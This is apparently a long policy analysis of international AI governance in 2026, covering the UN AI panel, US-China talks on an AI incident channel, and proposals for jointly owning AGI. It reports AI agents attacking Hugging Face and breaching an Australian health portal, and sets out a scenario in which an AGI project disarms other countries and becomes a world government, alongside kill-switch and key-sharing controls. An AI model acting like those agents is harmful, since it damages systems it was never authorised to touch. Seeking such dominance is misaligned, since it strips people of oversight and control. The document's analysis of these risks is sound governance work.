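- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

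Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency opened in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and could measure quantities of uranium and plutonium. The appeal does not define which capabilities would count as thresholds or who would measure them, and it includes no call to slow down.

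The two founders have left the venue open. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body inside the UN but did not want people to reject the idea just because of the UN's name, and Støre suggested that the smaller G7 and G20 groups might be more focused (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks the appeal misses the point. He argues that society is losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while those companies carried on. He says governments could instead enforce existing EU rules and hacking laws now, with penalties such as prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcement would be faster, but European law mainly reaches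 companies that sell in Europe, and it could not reassure the United States about a Chinese military project or China about an American one.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and the Associated Press reported that they warned of a risk to everyone. The Council had first met formally on AI in July 2023, when Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, spoke. It makes sense to hear from company leaders because they know things about their models that diplomats do not, but this also means that the Council learns about the danger from people who profit from the technology. The September briefing did not commit the two leaders or any government to anything.

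The Security Council can bind every UN member, which the General Assembly generally cannot. In April 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. President Bush had proposed it only seven months earlier. A similar resolution could require every country to make its AI developers report serious incidents. Some governments complained in 2004 that 15 countries were writing laws for all the others, and they would probably object to an AI resolution for the same reason.

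Any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution, and none of them signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

### The American and Chinese positions

In February the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This is a weak objection to the panel, which has no power to regulate, but a stronger one to what might come next, since the leaders who signed the September appeal want standards and verification.

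Trump went further in November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed any globalist regulation, or anything else that could control or restrain superintelligence, and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling. Since his government had already agreed to discuss AI directly with China, he seems willing to talk about the risks as long as other countries cannot outvote or constrain the United States.

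The American position is partly reasonable, because in a body with one vote per country, governments that build no frontier models could write rules for those that do and bear little of the burden. But the same governments may suffer from an accident they had no part in causing, and this externality gives them a claim to some say in the rules.

China has argued since 2023 that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. It voted for the panel and asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The new body might complement the UN by sharing technology with poorer countries, but it might also compete with the UN, because the host of a new organisation has unusual influence over its staff and agenda.

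China has given up very little by supporting the UN so far. The panel does not inspect anyone, and China gains goodwill among developing countries each time the United States votes against them. China would find verification harder to support. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its own industry by treaty. If so, the two countries' disagreement about the UN would mostly disappear if it gained power over them. China could show that it accepts outside scrutiny by backing an institution with inspectors.

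### The climate panel as a model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is an earlier UN body that links science to policy. Like the AI panel, it reviews published research and avoids recommending policies.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |
| Role of governments | Choose the topics, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Appoint the members and hear updates |
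| Source of evidence | Mostly public measurements and research | Public research and what companies disclose |
| Negotiations it informs | A climate treaty with yearly conferences | The Global Dialogue, which cannot adopt binding rules |

The faster schedule is necessary. According to one study in the AI panel's report, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so a six-year cycle would span at least ten doublings. But Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a group of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the climate panel's slow reviews help its conclusions stand up to scrutiny. The AI panel's briefs get less checking than its annual reports.

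The more important difference is the role of governments. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to guide the AI panel, while richer countries resisted anything that might let governments influence it. Governments approve climate summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the science later but also lets them delay or weaken the text. If the AI panel had needed every government's approval, the United States could have blocked the September brief. Because the panel was independent, it could publish, but the United States could also ignore it more easily.

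The comparison with climate science is weakest on evidence. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission. According to the AI panel's own report, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. An annual review of published research cannot fix this. Governments would have to require companies to disclose more, as some laws have begun to do.

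Even excellent scientific advice has limited effect. The climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped to produce a climate treaty two years later, yet fossil fuel carbon dioxide emissions were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. The scientists who advised on the ozone layer had more success, largely because their findings fed into a treaty under which governments could act on them, and the AI panel has no such treaty to advise.

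### How much could the UN do?

The best argument for the UN is that the alternatives leave out most countries. The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Some of them may later host data centres or run copied models, so their cooperation will matter. A shared assessment also helps a small country check claims by a company or a superpower that a product is safe.

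Chatham House doubts that this is enough. It argues that the UN cannot override powerful governments, lacks technical staff and tends to weaken agreements until everyone can accept them. It thinks a serious system may emerge only after a crisis. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of that idea, and within three months it led to a UN brief, an appeal by 20 countries and a voluntary American accord, but no binding international rule. A more damaging incident might have a different effect, but it would be unwise to wait for one.

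The UN is also slow. Its members took 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to a preliminary report. In that time, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter probably grew about fivefold.

American opposition would matter most for an inspectorate. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%. Inspectors with no access to American sites could check at most a quarter of that capacity. If China refused as well, they could check at most a tenth, and could not tell either country whether the other was restraining its AI development.

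A group of willing countries would still have some influence. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed the appeal, and the European Commission can already fine AI companies that sell in the EU. These governments could agree on common tests and make access to their markets depend on passing them. Using ASML's machines as leverage against the United States would be much riskier, because the machines contain American technology and most of the signatories rely on American protection or trade.

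The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. The United States has no veto there and would probably lose another vote. But the resolution gave the panel no new budget and asked for donations, so the panel's future depends partly on whether the governments that praised it will fund it.

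## The US-China talks on superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an understanding between them could matter more than anything the UN adopts. They have discussed AI on and off since 2024. By early December 2026, both governments had published a sentence on nuclear weapons and an agreement to keep talking and warn each other of AI incidents. American officials have described more, including a rule for military AI, but the Chinese government has not confirmed their accounts in the same terms.

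| Meeting | What both governments published | What one side or the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had exchanged views on AI | Chinese officials turned the talks to export controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A wider ban on AI in nuclear command and control |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No specific measures on AI | US officials: "guardrails" and a protocol against misuse |
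| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Trump: Xi liked the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text on AI | China: more cooperation on AI. US: "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon moved on to export controls. The official summaries fit this account. The White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

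Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The American chip controls gave them some reason for this suspicion. Daniel Remler, who attended the talks for the State Department, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. No Chinese participant has given a comparable account.

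In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published sentence covers only that decision, which is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. It would still let an AI system interpret radar warnings or recommend targets, and a president with ten minutes to decide might accept its advice. The promise provides for no inspections and probably required neither country to give up anything it wanted. Sullivan says he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem very interested.

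### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it publicly because it was so good at hacking. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Amodei thought Chinese models might match it within 6 to 12 months. American officials then began exploring an emergency channel with China before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

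During that visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists (AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). He thought such talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which ones, he replied, "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Tech Times found no equally specific statement from Beijing, and neither government appears to have published a protocol since.

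### The September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit that week.

A dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents are the firmest results of the talks so far, because each government announced them in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts. China's commerce ministry added that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks, and that they had already held the first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The next was due by the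 end of November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". This small disagreement is a reason to be cautious about American officials' accounts of what Xi has agreed to on more important subjects.

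### What happened in Shenzhen

The channel was still not operating in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the two governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but American accounts went further on two points.

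The first is "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), an aggregated report, says the two leaders agreed to establish these. But in the NBC interview it quotes, Trump said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This is a shared opinion at most, and Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

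The second claim, which Bessent made on CNBC on 20 November, is that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the rule in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once a general had approved the attack.

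TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The two presidents probably expressed similar views, since Xi often says that people should control AI and had accepted the narrower nuclear sentence in 2024. But a binding commitment seems unlikely, because they issued a written declaration on nuclear risks with Russia that same day and could have put a rule on military AI in writing too. The broader version would also seem inconsistent with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

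Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, though the talks in Shenzhen may have counted as a session. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit would be their fourth meeting of the year.

### How an incident channel would have to work

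A government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese network operators generally have to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but a model could behave dangerously inside a laboratory without causing a cybersecurity incident.

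Even a strict deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the problem. According to OpenAI's August incident report, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had a week to form its own view of who was responsible.

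The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one might mean most alerts arrived after the damage. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks the two leaders should speak quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

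Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff send and interpret these messages, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutes. Public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The hardest part may be making an alert believable without giving away secrets. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that this was an accident or a deliberate attack. Washington then says it was an accident. If Washington always reports accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after a proportion *f* of deliberate attacks, the probability that it really was one is

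0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × *f*) = 1 / (1 + *f*)

If *f* is 100%, Beijing learns nothing from the message and the probability stays at 50%. If *f* is 20%, the probability rises to about 83%, and if *f* is 5%, to about 95%. Washington could make lying harder by sharing the agent's logs and instructions, which Chinese experts could compare with what they saw on their own network. But those records might reveal how the model works or which flaws it used. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

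The arrangement does not include other countries. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, but nothing the United States and China have published would require either of them to warn Australia.

### Two Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which was working by the end of August. This "hotline" used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had to write their messages. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in which the Soviet Union supported Israel's enemies. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. He gave up almost nothing by sending the message, and it reduced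 the risk that Moscow would mistake the flight for an attack.

The hotline had no rules about when to use it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger, that of American and Soviet warships harassing and sometimes hitting each other. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. The two navies exchanged information about collisions, and their officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. Neither side had to give up any ships, and the agreement survived the worst years of the 1980s.

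As written, the AI channel resembles the hotline, but for most incidents it would probably need a list of dangerous actions and regular meetings between specialists, as in the naval agreement. Responsibility would also be harder to establish than after a collision at sea, when both captains know whose ships were involved. A country under attack by AI agents may not know who built them or whether anybody ordered the attack.

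A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a military hotline.

### Why the talks restarted

Fear of misuse probably explains the revival in May. Mythos had appeared only weeks earlier, and Bessent said his aim was to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists. Neither government wants criminal gangs to break into its banks, and the two could work together to prevent this without slowing their AI development.

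Fear of accidents fits the September agreement better. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the governments set up a channel for incidents, and Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents as a subject for later talks (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Chinese officials had called roughly the same danger academic in Geneva.

Trade diplomacy also mattered. The AI dialogue came in an eight-point package alongside $30 billion in reciprocal tariff reductions, and the two countries' trade negotiators lead it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China urgently needs to stop the succession of new export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. Friendly talks about AI safety let China stay on good terms with him while giving up little,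 which might explain why it went ahead with the talks in Shenzhen three days after new chip controls, even though the same subject had derailed the talks in Geneva.

The two governments seem to have chosen AI incidents as a subject out of fear, and the trade talks gave officials regular occasions to discuss it. Trade alone does not explain that choice, or why each step followed an alarming event. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it lapses and the AI channel survives, that would be good evidence that both sides' fear is real.

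### Is this as far as it goes?

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He sees little room for real cooperation because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In May he wrote that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" because its priority was closing the gap. American officials also remember earlier deals with China, including one on cybersecurity under President Obama, that they came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

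Sisson is more hopeful. She did not expect a breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Cold War history lends some support to this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months after agreeing to set up the hotline. But the first agreement did not necessarily lead to the second, because the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both. The record on AI is also discouraging, as the nuclear sentence of November 2024 led to no known talks for about 18 months, and it took a new model to restart them.

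The channel could still build trust if one side used it to admit an embarrassing accident before the other discovered it. In a trust dilemma, such an admission is better evidence of good faith than a summit statement. However, a country could report every accident honestly and still race to build superintelligence, since the agreement does not limit what either side develops.

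## Proposals for owning or building AGI jointly

Some proposals go much further than an incident channel between two governments and would settle who owns AGI, or stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. The table compares five of these proposals.

| Design | Owner | Who decides | Place of rivals such as China | Route to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | US government | The president and Congress | Shut out | American law and public money |
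| Laboratory like CERN | Member governments | A council of members | Could join, unless only allies may | A new treaty |
| Consortium like Intelsat | Governments and investors | Votes weighted by investment | Could buy a minority stake | A quick interim deal among allies |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Company boards, under the host state's laws | Could buy shares | Existing companies and stock markets |
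| International halt | Nobody, since building stops | The United States and China, by consensus | China helps to run it | A treaty, probably in stages |

Joint ownership would not end the race by itself. Bostrom points out that none of these ways of building AGI would stop other countries or companies from starting their own projects. Governments that wanted a single, careful project would also have to ban the others and enforce the ban.

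### A national project or a shared laboratory

The US government could take over the leading laboratories or build its own, as it did with the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for racing, expected something like this. He argued that a democratic state has courts, elections and a military chain of command to control a decisive technology, while a start-up has little more than its chief executive and board. A state can also protect model weights better than a company.

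Bostrom doubts that those controls would work on a secret project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. A national project would also need enormous public funding, and the existing companies would probably resist it. Rivals with no stake in it would have more reason to race or sabotage it.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared AGI project. European governments founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Each member state has one vote on its council and contributes according to national income. An AGI laboratory on this model would be fairer than a national project, and other great powers might find it easier to accept.

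CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available, whereas an AGI laboratory would have to keep its most important results secret while employing people from many countries, some of them perhaps protected by diplomatic status. Bostrom thinks preventing theft would be very difficult. Restricting membership to allies would help, but it would exclude China, whose inclusion is one of the main attractions of a global laboratory. An AGI laboratory would also cost far more than CERN, which spends well under $2 billion a year. Anthropic's compute commitments alone run to hundreds of billions.

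Bostrom concedes that governments might be more willing to give up their own AI projects for a joint laboratory than for an American company, even if they could buy shares in the company.

### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat is a closer precedent for a technology with large commercial uses. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes Intelsat's early history. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a worldwide system of communications satellites, partly to win a victory over the Soviet Union in space. The next year Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969,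 in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

Members supplied capital and paid for the service. In return they received satellite links, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Their votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, partly because the estimate included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The US share could not fall below 50.5%, regardless of who joined later.

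That majority was not enough for 14 kinds of important decision, which needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. If a dispute over certain matters, such as budgets or launches, lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

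The United States accepted from the start that it would lose this dominance. It had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40% and took management away from Comsat. American officials thought this was a fair trade for moving quickly and controlling the early decisions. They particularly wanted satellites in high, fixed positions, which could serve poorer countries through cheap ground stations.

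European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They joined Intelsat instead and negotiated as a bloc to get better terms. The Soviet Union had little reason to join, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic. It launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small. The Soviet Union lost influence and some business by staying out of Intelsat, but this did not threaten its survival. A government that expected AGI to be decisive would have much more reason to build its own.

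### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal on this history, which it describes as work in progress. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founding members would hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. The project would hire one or more existing laboratories to do the work. Members would agree not to train models outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations unless they had permission.

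Only governments would vote, in proportion to their shares. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide these alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

The two-thirds vote could be a weak check. If companies bought all of the 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or about 68%. The main limit on American power would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

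That limit would be hard to enforce. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and an American president might seize them once the project had built AGI. Forethought suggests giving all the founders access to switches that could shut the data centres down. It also suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed, but accepts that this may not be technically feasible. A host government would also find the weights easiest to copy while the model is running, because they must be usable then.

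China could join and buy shares but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its chip factories, because excluding it would make China more likely to join. China would have a small vote and some of the profits, but it would have to stop its own frontier training. Countries that refused to join would lose all AI-related trade with the project. Beijing's wish for independence in chips suggests that it would turn this offer down.

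Forethought answers the objection about speed by pointing out that Intelsat took only two years to get from an act of Congress to signed agreements, because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later. The AGI treaty Forethought proposes would also be temporary, lasting until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips. That gives allies more influence and may lead them to hold out for better terms.

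Joining would be expensive too. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by 2030. If members paid in proportion to their shares, the eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion for a single run.

### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave AGI to companies but let people everywhere own shares in those companies. He thought the situation in June 2025 was already fairly close to this, since investors could buy shares in Meta and Google's parent company. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought it closer. His model could have several competing companies or a single one that governments helped to take the lead, and he does not choose between them.

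In his example of a single American company, every share gives its owner part of the profits, but the voting rights differ:

- Class A shares carry one vote each, and anyone in the world might buy them.
- Class B shares carry ten votes, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might buy them.
- Class C shares carry 1,000 votes and could go to founders and other key parties, with the same restriction on citizenship.

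Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also invest, perhaps with each country limited to 20%. A Chinese state fund would then profit if the American company succeeded. Chinese officials and business leaders who owned shares themselves would have something to lose from sabotage or war.

Joint ownership works only if investors believe that the United States will not take the company from them. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties against nationalisation and punitive taxes. The company could also keep data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the US government could not easily reach them. Foreign governments might also hold digital keys to data centres in the United States. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the computers would run only while at least four kept sending a signal, so stopping them would take six countries. Bostrom also expects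 rich and powerful shareholders to defend the company because their money is in it.

The host state would still regulate the company and could ban a product, vet staff or stop the training of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom compares this with arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, which are private but answer to the government as their main customer and have officials stationed in their plants. If AI advanced too fast for normal rule-making, the company could meet regularly with a government task force or host officials on its premises.

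Protecting the company from the state can conflict with letting the state control it. A government that can stop a dangerous training run can also bully a company, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Defense Department. Data centres abroad could help a company escape a justified order as well as an unjust one. Bostrom notes that arms makers have handled the danger of seizure fairly well by lobbying and by spreading their factories across important political districts. But he concedes that AGI companies may be more exposed, because they could earn vast profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

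Foreign shareholders might also get dividends but not the technology. The United States could forbid exports of the best models, and it would collect most of the tax. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own AGI projects, and claims only that owning shares might make them smaller or less urgent. That seems plausible but hard to test, and a government that fears for its survival is unlikely to be reassured by a rise in the value of the shares.

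### What a Gini coefficient leaves out

To show that his model is fairer than a national project, Bostrom compares their Gini coefficients. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He supposes that all Americans hold equal stakes in a national project and nobody else has any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the calculation is as follows:

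1. Arrange everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot how much of the total people hold up to each point.
2. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises straight to 100%.
3. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, which is ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021.
4. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, which rounds to 0.96.

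Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, which nobody has measured precisely. He starts from 0.89 for all wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own about 35% of wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares. On these figures, open investment is more equal than a national project, even though he generously assumes that every American would have the same influence over it.

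The advantage would disappear if the national project took in a few allies. When one group holds equal stakes and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is simply 1 minus the group's share of the population. The nine founders in Forethought's proposal have about 9% of the world's people, so equal stakes for all their citizens would give about 0.91. (Forethought's actual shares would be less equal, because the United States gets most of them.)

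A Gini coefficient is also a poor measure of power. Suppose one person held 51% of a company's votes and everyone else in the world shared the other 49% equally. The coefficient would be only about 0.51, but that person could decide every majority vote. Share classes cause a similar problem. If founders owned 1% of a company in class C shares and the public owned 99% in class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom himself mentions that three large asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest US companies.

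Comparing share ownership also leaves out the host government, which could overrule the shareholders by law. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about who would profit from AGI, but much weaker evidence about who would control it.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Control would matter far more than profit if one project could dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how that might happen:

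1. Developers learn to make AGI reliably follow a set of goals or instructions, and the project's board has the final say over them.
2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence.
3. The project uses it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. Unless others intervene quickly, the project decides what happens next, which makes it a world government in practice. It could hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

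The third step is the most doubtful, for the same reasons that James Fearon doubts AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Forethought argues only that nobody can rule the scenario out, and accepts that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project needs suppliers it does not control.

If the scenario is realistic, the rules of an AGI project could become the constitution of the world. Forethought therefore prefers governments to companies, and several governments to one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Countries would have weighted votes, with the weights fixed so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly and treats the scenario as one consideration among many.

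Forethought would restrict control to democracies for two further reasons. The United States would probably refuse a global vote, and many people elsewhere favour authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. It adds that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth multiplies it by only about ten. That is a good argument against dictatorship, but billions of people would still be left out, and they might reasonably reject a government they had no part in choosing.

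Bostrom's case for companies conflicts with parts of this reasoning. Forethought argues that company law was not designed to govern political power, so an AGI company might end up obeying its chief executive or largest shareholders. Bostrom answers that property law is at least old and well tested, whereas a new international body would not be. He also thinks power is safer when a company and a government can each block the other. His argument is persuasive while courts and police can still enforce the law against the company. It would fail at the third step of Forethought's argument, when the company no longer had to obey the courts or police.

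Forethought and Bostrom also disagree about whether a company could stay private. Forethought expects the government to take over any company close to superintelligence, probably in haste and without foreign partners, so it would rather have governments plan a joint project in advance. Bostrom wants the consequences of a takeover to be serious enough that it never happens. But Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government because its own government could seize it, a safeguard that Bostrom's protections would weaken if they worked.

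Bostrom would offer shares and some votes to almost anyone, including China, in the hope that rivals with a stake will be less desperate. Forethought would share benefits widely and promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Both approaches depend on promises that China could not enforce once the other side had superintelligence.

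Bostrom and Forethought both propose interim arrangements, but Forethought worries more about who will be in charge when the interim ends. Bostrom means his model to last only until full superintelligence, when he expects people to understand the situation better and to be able to ask AI for advice about new institutions. If progress is gradual and several companies stay close together, Bostrom's model has the practical advantage that most of it already exists. If one project pulls far ahead within months, Forethought is right that its owners will matter more than any later plan for reform. A joint government project would be most useful in that second case, but governments would also have the least time to set one up.

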